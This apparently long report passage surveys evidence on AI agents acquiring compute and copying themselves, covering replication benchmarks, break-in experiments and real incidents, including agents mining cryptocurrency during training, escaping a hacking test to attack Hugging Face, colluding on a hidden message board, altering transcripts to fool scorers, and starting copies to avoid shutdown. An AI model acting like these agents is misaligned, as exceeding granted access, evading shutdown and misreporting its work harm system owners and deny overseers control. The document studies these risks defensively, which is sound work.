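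Living things show that small self-copying machines are possible, and some algae double in a couple of hours. But algae can't generate electricity, form large stable structures or move energy over long distances, so Binder concludes that nothing like them could power an economy. Molecular machines might overcome those limits, but they would still need energy and materials, and nobody knows how to build them. Lee thinks AI would probably work out how eventually, though perhaps only after decades. Cotra doesn't think anyone can be confident that the probability is very low.

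Until the agent had such machines, it would need a laboratory with equipment, ordered DNA, and people or robots to run the experiments. Defenders could refuse it all of these. But a few experiments use so little compute, energy or matter that a cap on quantities would miss them, so defenders would have to control access to particular equipment and materials instead.

Manufacturing in space would make resources almost unlimited. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* estimates that solar power on Earth could supply about 3,000 times as much energy as the economy captures now, and that solar power elsewhere in the solar system could supply a billion times more than that. Caps set on Earth would do little to constrain an agent with a growing industry in space. But someone would first have to launch a set of machines that could mine and refine materials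 and replace all their own parts. No such set exists even on Earth, where spare parts and technicians are close by.

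## Controlled experiments: can AI agents obtain machines and copy themselves?

An agent that can't build its own machines may still be able to rent other people's or break into them, then set up a working copy of itself without human help, which researchers call self-replication. If agents could do this reliably, refusing to sell them chips would achieve much less, because millions of chips are already connected to networks. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues studied early forms of these abilities under the name "autonomous replication and adaptation" and warned that once a system has them, limiting what it can do may become much harder.

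### Replication in parts

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides replication into four stages. An agent must obtain its own weights, get money or compute, install itself on a new machine, and keep that machine without coming back under human control. The institute wrote 20 task families covering these stages, using simulated services such as payment processors and cloud providers.

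RepliBench tested seven frontier models. In 15 of the 20 task families, the best model had more than a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions of the tasks, it met that standard in nine families. The standard is lenient, since an agent that succeeds in only 7% of attempts would meet it. An agent can retry freely in a simulation, but a real cloud company might close its account after the first attempt.

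The models did best where a website or program gave clear instructions. They could rent suitable servers and send cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. All of them failed a simulated version of the identity checks that banks and some cloud companies use, although the institute expected better image generators to change that. They also struggled to get weights past realistic security and to set up copies that would keep running. Some scores may be too low because models avoided the task, for example by claiming to have finished when they had done nothing.

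Later models did much better. According to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were still weakest at installing themselves and keeping their machines. The institute had no evidence of any model trying to replicate spontaneously.

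An agent that scores 60% on separate tasks could have a much lower or higher chance of replicating. If it had an independent 60% chance at each of the four stages, it would complete all four in only 13% of attempts. But if it could start again after every failure, 20 tries would give it a 94% chance of at least one success, so much depends on whether anyone notices the failures.

### Breaking in and leaving a copy

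In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research tested several of the stages together. They told agents to break into a server, copy a model and its supporting software onto it, and check that the copy could answer questions. Because the agents were following instructions, the results measure whether they could do this, not whether they would try it on their own.

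Agents running on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they instead installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

| Model running the agent | What it copied | Success rate, excluding refusals | Successes in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen | 6% | 2 of 36 |
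| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen | 16% | 6 of 43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen | 81% | 29 of 40 |
| GPT-5 | Qwen | 0% | 0 of 50 |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen | 0% | 0 of 127 |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen | 33% | 12 of 82 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Itself | 19% | 9 of 124 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Itself | 0% | 0 of 26 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Itself | 13% | 4 of 31 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Itself | 33% | 16 of 59 |

Refusals lowered some totals a lot, but defenders can't rely on them. Anyone with a model's weights can train refusals away, and an untrusted agent might not refuse in the first place.

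The Claude models improved only at the work that follows the break-in, which is the routine technical work of moving a large model and installing it. Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 gained full control of the server every time they didn't refuse, but they usually failed to get the copy running. Opus 4.6, released nine months after Opus 4, gained control slightly less often but usually got the copy running. AI companies want their agents to be good at this kind of technical work, so they will probably keep improving at it whether or not anyone is thinking about replication.

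A copy is more dangerous if it can make further copies. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy broke into the next server, and nobody intervened after the first instruction. But the larger Qwen model succeeded in only 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, although the targets also differed. At those rates, an agent with one attempt at each step would complete all three about one time in a thousand.

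The servers were also much easier targets than most real ones. Each had one simple flaw and no monitoring or other layers of defence. Each stored login details where a real server rarely would, and the agents knew which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding servers that have suitable chips and that an agent can reach and break into.

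Jamieson O'Reilly, a security specialist who wasn't involved, compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He expects even moderate monitoring to catch an agent that sends 100 gigabytes through a company's network each time it takes a machine, according to Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*. Air and colleagues note that large transfers are routine where people work with AI models, and they cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion. O'Reilly is probably right about ordinary office networks, but offices have few AI chips. A large transfer would attract less attention in the data centres that have them.

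Slowing the transfer could still help. The larger Qwen model and its copies each took up about 119 gigabytes. If a server could receive only 10 megabits per second, each copy would take at least 26 hours to arrive instead of less than an hour. Defenders would have to limit traffic from every source, because some agents downloaded the public weights from the internet. The limit would also hinder legitimate AI work on the server.

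All the models copied in these tests were small, needing only one or two data-centre chips each, whereas a frontier model needs a few dozen. An escaped frontier model would have to take several servers and make them work together, which Air and colleagues did not test.

### When the operator takes machines away

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that already had machines and were losing them. Each agent ran as a service on a cluster, a group of computers that operators manage as one system. The researchers told it to keep the service available and warned it that the operator might reduce the number of running copies to save resources. An automated process then kept shutting copies down.

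To succeed, the agent had to start a separate group of copies that the process didn't control. The obvious response was to start more copies in the same group, but the process would shut those down too. Liu and colleagues tested 21 model variants, mostly from 2024 and the first half of 2025, and seven succeeded at least once.

| Model | Started an extra copy | Set up a separate group | Went above three copies |
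|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 40% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 20% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 20% | 60% |
| Qwen3-32B, without thinking | 100% | 10% | 70% |
| The other 14 variants | 0–100% | 0% | 0–70% |

Every rate is a multiple of 10%, which suggests about ten runs per model. That is too few to rank models with similar scores.

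The agents' instructions told them to take "appropriate measures" to keep the service running, and starting another copy is an ordinary way to do that. This explains their behavior more simply than Liu and colleagues' description of agents escaping a threat to their survival. The agents also had permission to use the cluster, so the test doesn't show that they could obtain a machine.

The results are more useful as evidence about agents working within a company's budget. Many agents took more than they needed, often without solving the problem. Liu and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which some models copied themselves less when resources were scarce, but a threat of shutdown could make them start copying again even when their instructions prohibited it. A company that wants to cap an agent's compute should therefore use a quota that the agent has no permission to change.

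### Television boxes instead of data centres

Much cheaper machines can also run an AI model, though very slowly. In an Anthropic study, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android television boxes that cost about $55 each. Together, the boxes produced 0.39 tokens (fragments of words) per second, or roughly 1,000 words an hour.

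In a separate test, a larger open-weight model, GLM-5.2, tried to spread a small model through a network of eight simulated Android devices. It reached all eight in four out of five trials. The devices didn't require a login, so Zhou and Freeman consider the result an upper bound on success in the real world. GLM-5.2 ran on a separate server because the devices were too small for it. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), Gregory Kurtzer, the chief executive of the software company CIQ, objected that this wasn't self-replication at all. He has a good point, because GLM-5.2 was copying a different model rather than itself.

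Zhou and Freeman roughly estimate that a model small enough to run on such devices could match GLM-5.2's performance by the end of 2026, if small models keep improving at their past rate. Such a model could then copy itself rather than a different model.

Even a very large collection of these devices would provide little compute. Criminals infected more than two million devices, mostly Android television boxes, to build the Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices. Zhou and Freeman estimate that this many devices would have about the computing power of 40 H100s, according to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026). An agent could get as much from a few racks of smuggled chips for about $2 million. The botnet would count for little under a cap on compute, but defenders would find it far harder to switch off than one room of servers.

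### What the evidence adds up to

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the quality of 19 studies on dangerous AI abilities and behaviour. Three of the researchers judged whether each study measured what it claimed to, whether it covered the whole ability, and whether its results would carry over to real conditions. Their labels describe the strength and direction of the evidence and are not estimates of probability.

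Only two of the studies they rated dealt with replication. They judged RepliBench to be weak evidence that AI systems could not yet replicate, and an experiment in which a Qwen model copied itself onto another machine to be weak evidence that AI systems could. With one study on each side, they labelled replication "speculative" overall, as their rules required.

The two results differ partly because the experiments tested different steps. Air and colleagues report that the Qwen model succeeded in 70% of attempts, but it started with direct access to the other machine. RepliBench also tested the steps before and after copying. Models could rent machines, but they failed the identity checks and struggled to keep copies running. A model can therefore be good at copying itself and still fail at other steps it would need to replicate in the real world.

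Uuk and colleagues searched for studies only up to August 2025, so they didn't rate any of the 2026 experiments. Air and colleagues' work would probably count as further weak evidence that replication is possible, enough to make the overall evidence favour that conclusion. It wouldn't show whether an agent could carry out the full sequence against real defences. No study in the review scored highly on realism. A convincing test of replication in the wild would require releasing an agent that researchers might be unable to recover, and Uuk and colleagues think that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous abilities realistically.

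### Taking a machine and keeping it

Palisade built a simulator that extends its results to a world with unlimited targets. In it, Claude Opus 4.6 produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. One attempt by each copy every 45 minutes at an 81% success rate gives about the same number, because 1.81^16 is roughly 13,000. This assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus 4.6, but the model Opus installed was Qwen, which had a 19% success rate. At 19%, the same calculation gives 16 copies. If each copy were a frontier model that needed 40 chips, 13,000 copies would need 520,000 chips, about a third of the compute at Colossus 2.

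Palisade describes its figure as a theoretical upper limit. It also assumes that defenders never remove a copy. If each copy makes *n* attempts before its removal and each attempt has a probability *p* of producing another working copy, then the average number of successors is

*R* = *n* × *p*.

The population grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. These experiments measured *p* on easy targets, but none measured *n*. If *p* is 6%, a copy needs about 17 attempts to replace itself, which would take less than a day at one attempt an hour. If defenders took ten days to find each copy, it could make 240 attempts, and *p* would have to fall below 0.4% for the population to shrink. Real defences might well push *p* that low, particularly once the agent had used up the easiest targets.

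Keeping a large amount of compute would be harder than spreading. Suppose an agent wanted to hold 10,000 hijacked chips for the months it might need to train a successor, and defenders took back each chip after ten days on average. The agent would have to seize 1,000 new chips every day, and each loss could interrupt the training. An agent that only wanted to survive could manage with far fewer machines, even if it lost most of them.

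When internet providers quarantined customers whose household devices had been hijacked by Mirai, an older botnet, 92% of the infections were gone within 14 days, compared with 74% among customers who were not notified, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Anthropic alerte sur des IA capables de se copier seules* (2026). If infections were removed at a steady rate, quarantine would shrink any population that would otherwise take more than about four days to double. Without notification, the threshold would be about seven days. Zhou and Freeman expect an AI replicator on such devices to double in a matter of days, so internet providers' response could decide whether it spread or died out.

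Defenders would also have to maintain the quarantine. If it cleared 92% of two million devices and then stopped, the remaining 160,000, doubling every four days, could grow back to two million in about two weeks.

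## Incidents: AI agents and criminals taking compute that is not theirs

The agents in the replication experiments broke into machines because researchers told them to. Outside the laboratory, agents have misused their owners' chips and broken into other companies' computers without being told to. Criminals steal compute more often, and some now use AI agents to find it. These incidents show roughly how much the thieves got and how the thefts were discovered, but not how common such theft is, because nobody knows how many thefts have gone unnoticed.

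### An agent that mined cryptocurrency

A team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba trained a coding agent called ROME on Alibaba's cloud. During training, ROME ran commands in a test environment that was supposed to be closed off. The cloud firewall flagged attempts to reach the company's internal network, along with traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining.

The developers first suspected a misconfigured server or an outside hacker, according to *Let It Flow* (2025). But the alerts came back at irregular intervals over several training runs, always while the agent was running code, and the logs showed that the agent had started the activity itself. It had switched some of its training chips to cryptocurrency mining and opened a connection to an outside computer that could have let somebody control the server remotely.

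None of ROME's tasks called for either action. The developers describe both as "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which an agent tries many actions and the ones that score well become more likely. An instrumental action normally serves a further goal, but the developers don't identify one, and mined coins wouldn't have helped ROME write code. It may have been trying out commands like those in its training data. The difference matters to defenders because an agent seeking money would look for another way to get it after they blocked the first.

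The developers don't report how many chips the agent diverted or for how long. As a longer-term response, they added examples of safe behaviour to its training.

The first warning came from the firewall, not the training results, even though mining took compute away from training. The firewall could flag the mining because miners have to communicate with the outside world. If ROME had used the same chips to run a second copy of itself without outside contact, the firewall would probably have missed it.

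### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests how well models can exploit software flaws. Each agent ran in an isolated environment that was meant to have no internet access, but some got out. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran code on 41 production machines at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, though its GPT-5.6 Sol model also took part. According to OpenAI, the agents took less than 13 hours to get from one machine to administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's clusters.

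METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents had set up or joined an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to join the attack. The agents were trying to get a passing score on their test, and many had tasks that turned out to be impossible, so they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer.

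The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as proof of success, but they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented a transcript check, so the agents could have cheated without leaving their test environment.

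OpenAI gives more weight to the agents' search for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks that stealing answers was secondary. METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable, so the details may change. But neither OpenAI nor METR suggests that the agents were trying to acquire compute.

They don't seem to have gained much, either. The 41 machines processed datasets for Hugging Face's website, and the agents used them mainly to collect passwords and data. The agents' models kept running on OpenAI's chips, so the agents still depended on OpenAI. METR reports that many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons it couldn't determine, and that the attack then wound down. OpenAI didn't yet know about the attack, so it can't have ended the runs for that reason. Losing their compute still seems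 to have slowed the agents down.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion before OpenAI did, through a combination of security alerts, which it sorts with a language model. Its staff closed the flaws, replaced the stolen passwords and rebuilt the affected machines, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI did not discover that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, while following up an alert about agents attacking its internal network.

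OpenAI then stopped the test and removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. By 23 July, staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but on 29 July they found another version and shut that down too. OpenAI needed more than a week to be sure it had stopped everything, even though it owned the chips, the network and the model.

OpenAI had also missed earlier chances. On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, after agents had overloaded an internal service, OpenAI found that they had taken control of it. It took the service offline, blocked the flaws it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had set up a new message board.

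On 19 July, agents running a different model found keys and code left over from the earlier attacks on OpenAI's network and used them to regain administrator access. Defenders who shut down an agent therefore also have to find and remove the keys and code it leaves behind, or another agent can use them to continue the attack.

Hugging Face's investigators tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked them because the filters couldn't distinguish investigators from attackers. The investigators instead ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines. Rules that deny attackers access to powerful models can also block defenders, so defenders need to arrange access before an emergency.

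Two months earlier, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) had concluded that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents that run without people's knowledge or permission. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down, though METR expected them to get better at this within months. The events of July fit that assessment fairly well, because OpenAI's agents got far while nobody was seriously investigating them and lost most of their access soon after somebody did.

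### Criminals who steal access to models

In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec used a decoy disguised as an unprotected AI model to catch an agent built to run on other people's models. In such an attack, the hijacked model plans what to do, the operators' software carries it out, and the model's owner pays for the computing. The operators sent the decoy the agent's complete instructions. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* reports that these instructions told the agent to find new targets, steal passwords and install cryptocurrency miners, and allowed up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

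The agent also had tools for finding more unprotected models and leaked keys. TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* reports that Symantec therefore thinks the agent's operators meant it to sustain itself, using the access it stole to steal more. The replication experiments tried to measure this kind of growth, although this agent would spread to new models rather than copy one.

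Symantec's evidence shows what the operators intended but not whether they succeeded. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the decoy didn't run the agent's tools, and Symantec gives no number of victims. The decoy recorded more than 127,000 requests from tens of thousands of addresses, but most came from people or programs looking for open models or trying stolen keys. A decoy can expose an agent's methods, but it can't stop copies running on somebody else's server.

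Attackers have many real targets. Early in 2026, researchers found 175,000 publicly reachable servers in 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for hosting AI models, according to Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores* (2026). About half could take actions as well as write text.

In March, an attacker stole one of METR's API keys, a code that lets software use a company's models and charges the usage to the key's owner (METR, 2026). Over three weeks, the thief used about $600,000 worth of credits on publicly available models. The models' developer had given METR the credits for free, so there was no spending limit and no bill that would have revealed the theft. Very heavy usage and strange error messages were also normal for METR's staff, who test models on a large scale. They eventually realised that the extra usage didn't belong to any evaluation,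 shut down the machine that had exposed the key and replaced the keys on it.

A smaller customer has less normal activity to hide a theft. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) describes a company in Mexico that usually spent $180 a month on AI. After somebody stole its API key, it was billed about $82,000 in roughly two days. The daily loss was about $41,000, compared with $29,000 at METR, but the METR theft lasted ten times as long. A patient thief would therefore gain more by stealing from a large customer. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* describes another organisation that discovered the fraud only after its bill had reached nearly $1 million.

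Many thieves resell what they steal. Google's threat researchers found that the average price of a stolen AI account more than doubled during 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). They also saw more buyers and more sellers (Biometric Update, *Google warns AI agents are automating credential theft at unprecedented scale*). Since prices rose even with more sellers, demand has probably grown faster than supply. The researchers also found a server that held more than 23,800 stolen passwords, keys and other secrets, some for AI services.

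Sellers still offer stolen access at discounts of up to 97%, according to LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription costs $6. Some sellers replace an account for free if the AI company blocks it. Buyers therefore lose very little when a company blocks accounts one at a time. To keep out an untrusted agent, the company would have to recognise the same customer behind each new account.

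Other intruders take over the computers themselves. LB.ua reports that criminals and state-backed groups have broken into companies' cloud servers and installed their own models there. Mitchell describes an intruder who got into a company's cloud account, started new machines and then asked for a larger allowance of graphics chips. The provider has a good chance to catch a thief at that point, because it can check with the real customer before approving the request.

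An escaped agent couldn't use an API key to run its own weights, because the key only gives access to the provider's models. But if the agent was built on one of those models, it could use stolen keys to run more copies of that model without stealing the weights. The provider could end this by withdrawing the model, as OpenAI did with its research model. Withdrawing a commercial model would also cut off every paying customer, so a provider would probably hesitate unless it had strong evidence.

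### Which incidents would happen again

It's hard to tell from a single incident whether other agents would do the same. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) investigated this by rebuilding reported incidents as offline tests with a system called ROGUE-AI. They built 108 tests of 96 incidents from 253 reports, and each test had a control version that left out only the supposed cause. The reported harm occurred in 89% of the tests. Five current models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek made the original mistake in 18% to 33% of runs, compared with at most 1% of runs of the control versions.

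The test most relevant to stolen access recreates an incident in which an OpenAI agent entered Australian government health portals. In the test, the models used a sign-in saved in the browser to enter a restricted area in 14 of 15 runs, and in none of the 30 control runs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also started with passwords that people had left exposed. It therefore seems common for current models to use whatever access is within reach, which is a good reason to keep cloud account keys away from agents that don't need them.

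In 62 of the 72 incidents that did real-world harm, the agent was doing its assigned task and missed a hazard, with no attacker involved. Requiring the user to confirm risky actions prevented all the harm in the tests where Wang and colleagues tried it. This should work well for a careless agent, but an untrusted one might mislead the user about what it was asking to do.

ROGUE-AI provides little evidence on whether the two largest agent incidents would recur. It excludes research prototypes, which probably rules out ROME, and a test that costs about $3 to build can't recreate 700 agents cooperating for days. Its tests could also miss rare behaviour. If an agent turned to mining in one run out of 1,000, 15 runs would have a 1.5% chance of revealing it, and testers would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance. Companies run agents far more often than that during training, so they may see behaviour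 that never appears in a test.

### How much compute theft has yielded

The reports give the value of the stolen access in dollars rather than chips, but we can roughly convert it. If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and the whole price of using a model goes to renting chips, the METR thief had the use of about 480 H100s for three weeks. This estimate is probably too high, because AI companies charge for more than chips.

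The table compares this with other sources of compute. The figure for open servers assumes each is as powerful as an H100, which is surely a large overestimate.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents | Share of Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimwolf botnet (two million household devices) | 40 | 0.003% |
| METR key, over three weeks | 480 | 0.03% |
| Mexican company's key, over two days | 690 | 0.05% |
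| All 175,000 open Ollama servers | At most 175,000 | 12% |
| Chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 44% |

Matching even 1% of Colossus 2 would take more than 30 simultaneous thefts the size of METR's. If the METR thief had somehow been able to train on those 480 chips, three weeks would have given about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than 1% of 10^26 FLOP, a level that most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below, according to the company's Jared Kaplan.

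But 480 chips could run 12 copies of a frontier model at 40 chips each. Running a single copy would cost about $2,400 a day at the same rental price. Theft on the known scale could therefore keep an escaped agent running, but couldn't make it a serious rival to a frontier company. Defenders could tolerate theft on that scale under a relative cap, but not if a dozen copies were dangerous on their own.

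These amounts also depended on what the thieves were using the compute for. The criminals wanted cheap AI or cryptocurrency, and OpenAI's agents were trying to pass a test. In its June progress report, METR said it knew of no agents outside artificial scenarios that had taken extreme actions to gain long-term power. An agent trying to get as much compute as possible might have taken far more from the same victims.

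### The alarms that worked and the thefts nobody noticed

None of the alarms in these cases measured how much compute an agent was using. ROME triggered a firewall alert, and Hugging Face's system detected a pattern in its security alerts. At OpenAI, the alert that finally led to the shutdown concerned unusual requests for access. METR's staff did notice the volume of usage, but only after three weeks. METR has since added spending alerts where it can, and now monitors its keys for unusual use. To enforce a cap on compute, defenders would also have to compare the number of chips each job uses with the number it should need.

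OpenAI's monitoring tool worked in June, but people misjudged what it had found, so more alarms wouldn't have solved the problem. Agents in a hacking test are supposed to do suspicious things, which gave the responders an innocent explanation for the alert. An AI company that runs thousands of such agents will have an innocent explanation for almost anything they do. Stopping a test whenever agents interact with a system outside it would avoid relying on people's judgement of alerts, but it would cause many interruptions.

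The known cases are probably larger and clumsier than the typical theft. Crystal Morin of the security company Sysdig told IT Brew, in *What is LLMjacking, and why should IT pros care?*, that a thief who uses a modest amount may go unnoticed, while one who uses 2 billion tokens a day may cause a visible spike. To use invented percentages, if companies catch 80% of large thefts and 10% of small ones, then a record of 80 large thefts and 10 small ones means that there were 100 of each. An escaped agent would have good reason to keep its thefts small. A thief who had taken only enough from METR to run one copy would have used about a twelfth as much, and METR might never have noticed.

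OpenAI's later searches suggest that live monitoring can miss many cases. Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* reports that by 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have affected them. These cases didn't necessarily involve taking compute, and some were minor, such as agents leaving messages on public wiki pages. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also acknowledged that their models accessed outside systems without permission, which they blamed on test environments mistakenly connected to the internet.

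Searching old records works only if the records are accurate. The ExploitGym agents studied how to alter their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. The agents were trying to fool a scorer, but the same changes could mislead an investigator.

There is no known case of an AI agent secretly holding stolen compute for months for its own purposes. That is reassuring only if such a case would probably have been discovered. If ten cases had occurred and each had a 5% chance of discovery, there would be a 60% chance that none had been discovered.

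## Crisis exercises: cutting off an AI that has already spread

OpenAI needed more than a week to stop its agents in July 2026, although it owned the chips they ran on. If an escaped agent had copies on thousands of machines with different owners in different countries, no single order would stop them all. Evidence about what defenders could do at that stage comes mainly from role-playing exercises, a study of last resorts, and a recent case in which a government disconnected its country from the internet.

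### The Robot Insurgency exercises

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Each session lasted two hours. RAND designed the exercise for 10 to 16 people, who needed no preparation and played the senior officials advising the US president in a crisis.

In the first turn, a cyberattack on driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Similar reports are coming in from around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible. In the second turn, a week later, participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack, have spread through machines worldwide and have started taking over factories. The agents don't communicate, and nobody knows their goals.

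The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. They considered an attack by China an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan, but if AI agents had launched the attack, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. The United States could hardly do both, so participants wanted a much faster way to trace attacks. The scenario's week of uncertainty is realistic, since OpenAI took nine days to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents.

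In all four sessions, participants wanted to shut down dangerous machines without shutting down everything else. They didn't know which machines were dangerous, or whether the government could coordinate a shutdown with the companies that make and run them, some of which are abroad. Some suggested building physical switches into robots and control systems, since an agent might control the software. They also wanted a list of infrastructure to unplug first. The best they could find was the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which was not detailed enough.

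By the second turn, participants expected the agents to have damaged some infrastructure beyond easy recovery. They wanted backup systems for finance, food and health care, and one group pointed out that it would also need a communication channel the agents hadn't compromised. In two sessions, participants argued about whether civilians should destroy machines that might be dangerous. Some saw this as civil defence, while others feared people would wreck equipment the country needed.

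### What the exercises can show

Many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once agents had spread that far. This is an opinion about an imaginary opponent, since RAND decided in advance how far the agents had spread, and a two-hour discussion can't test whether a shutdown would work.

RAND also withheld the attacker's identity in the first turn, so participants could be expected to ask for it. Players in RAND's six "Cyber Surprise" sessions also didn't know who was behind the attacks, yet many favoured aggressive action against China, according to Faster, Please!'s *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*. That uncertainty was built into the sessions too, so they add little evidence about how hard attribution would be. They do suggest that an agent could gain a lot by making its attack look like one country's attack on another, because the countries might then fight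 each other instead of searching for the agent.

Of the 50 participants in the Robot Insurgency exercises, 17 were current or former US officials, 11 of them in the same session. The rest were analysts, nearly half of them junior. A real crisis would involve more experienced people with staff and lawyers. The exercises are therefore better at revealing missing preparations than at predicting decisions. RAND uses them to find those gaps, and Girven, who works on the series, describes the goal as preparedness rather than prediction.

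AI companies also run their own exercises. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot "the day after"* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that the companies' planning for a catastrophe focuses mainly on educating members of Congress. Educating them may influence later laws, but it won't help anyone find the compromised machines.

### Nuclear explosions at high altitude

Some participants suggested using electromagnetic pulses against the agents. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for RAND, examines this idea, along with shutting down the internet and using other AI systems against the rogue one. It covers only actions with worldwide reach that the United States could potentially take alone and at short notice, against an AI that posed an imminent and catastrophic threat.

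A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse that creates sudden high voltages in wires and circuits. At its peak of about 50,000 volts per metre, the pulse would put 500 volts across a one-centimetre antenna, which could destroy small electronic components. But a metal-sided building without windows would weaken the field tenfold, and large computing facilities may have similar shielding. Only an actual detonation could show how many chips would survive.

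One explosion would produce at least three-quarters of the maximum field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, roughly the area of Iceland. Vermeer estimates that it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States at that strength, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. The explosions would have to be spaced out in time so that the atmosphere could recover.

Long cables pick up more of the pulse, so the power grid is especially vulnerable. The attack could therefore leave many of the agent's chips intact while cutting off electricity to hospitals and water pumps. Other nuclear powers would also see what looked like a first strike and might retaliate. Vermeer concludes that the option may not be viable, and that cutting the power to a particular region or group of data centres would be better if defenders knew which to target.

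### Shutting down the internet

The purpose of an internet shutdown would be to stop the agent from spreading and its copies from coordinating. One method uses the routing system, through which networks exchange information about which addresses they can reach. If all the largest network providers withdrew their routes at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these providers are probably outside the United States, and automatic monitoring might restore the routes.

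Another target is the domain name system, which translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations, nine of them headquartered in the United States, run its 13 root servers. Shutting down these servers would stop most name lookups only after about a day, because other computers keep copies of the records. People would struggle to find websites, but a capable agent could use numerical addresses it had stored.

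Defenders could also disconnect the internet's physical links. The internet has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned submarine cables. Vermeer thinks that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some important groups of cables could disrupt most traffic. But the agent could still use satellites and private links, and its copies could cooperate even over slow connections.

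None of these methods would remove the agent from machines it already occupied. People would have to find and delete it while coordinating without the internet.

### Using AI against AI

The "digital vermin" mentioned earlier would break into the same machines as the agent and waste their processing time on useless calculations. They would presumably slow down legitimate software too. Their designers could include an off switch for use after the crisis, but the agent might find it first.

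Vermeer also considers a "hunter/killer" AI that would search for the agent and delete it. Of the last resorts, this one makes the most of the defenders' lead in resources, because they could give it whole data centres to run on while the agent had to scavenge for machines. But it would be difficult to control. A tightly restricted hunter might be too weak to win, and one with as much freedom as its target could become a second untrusted agent.

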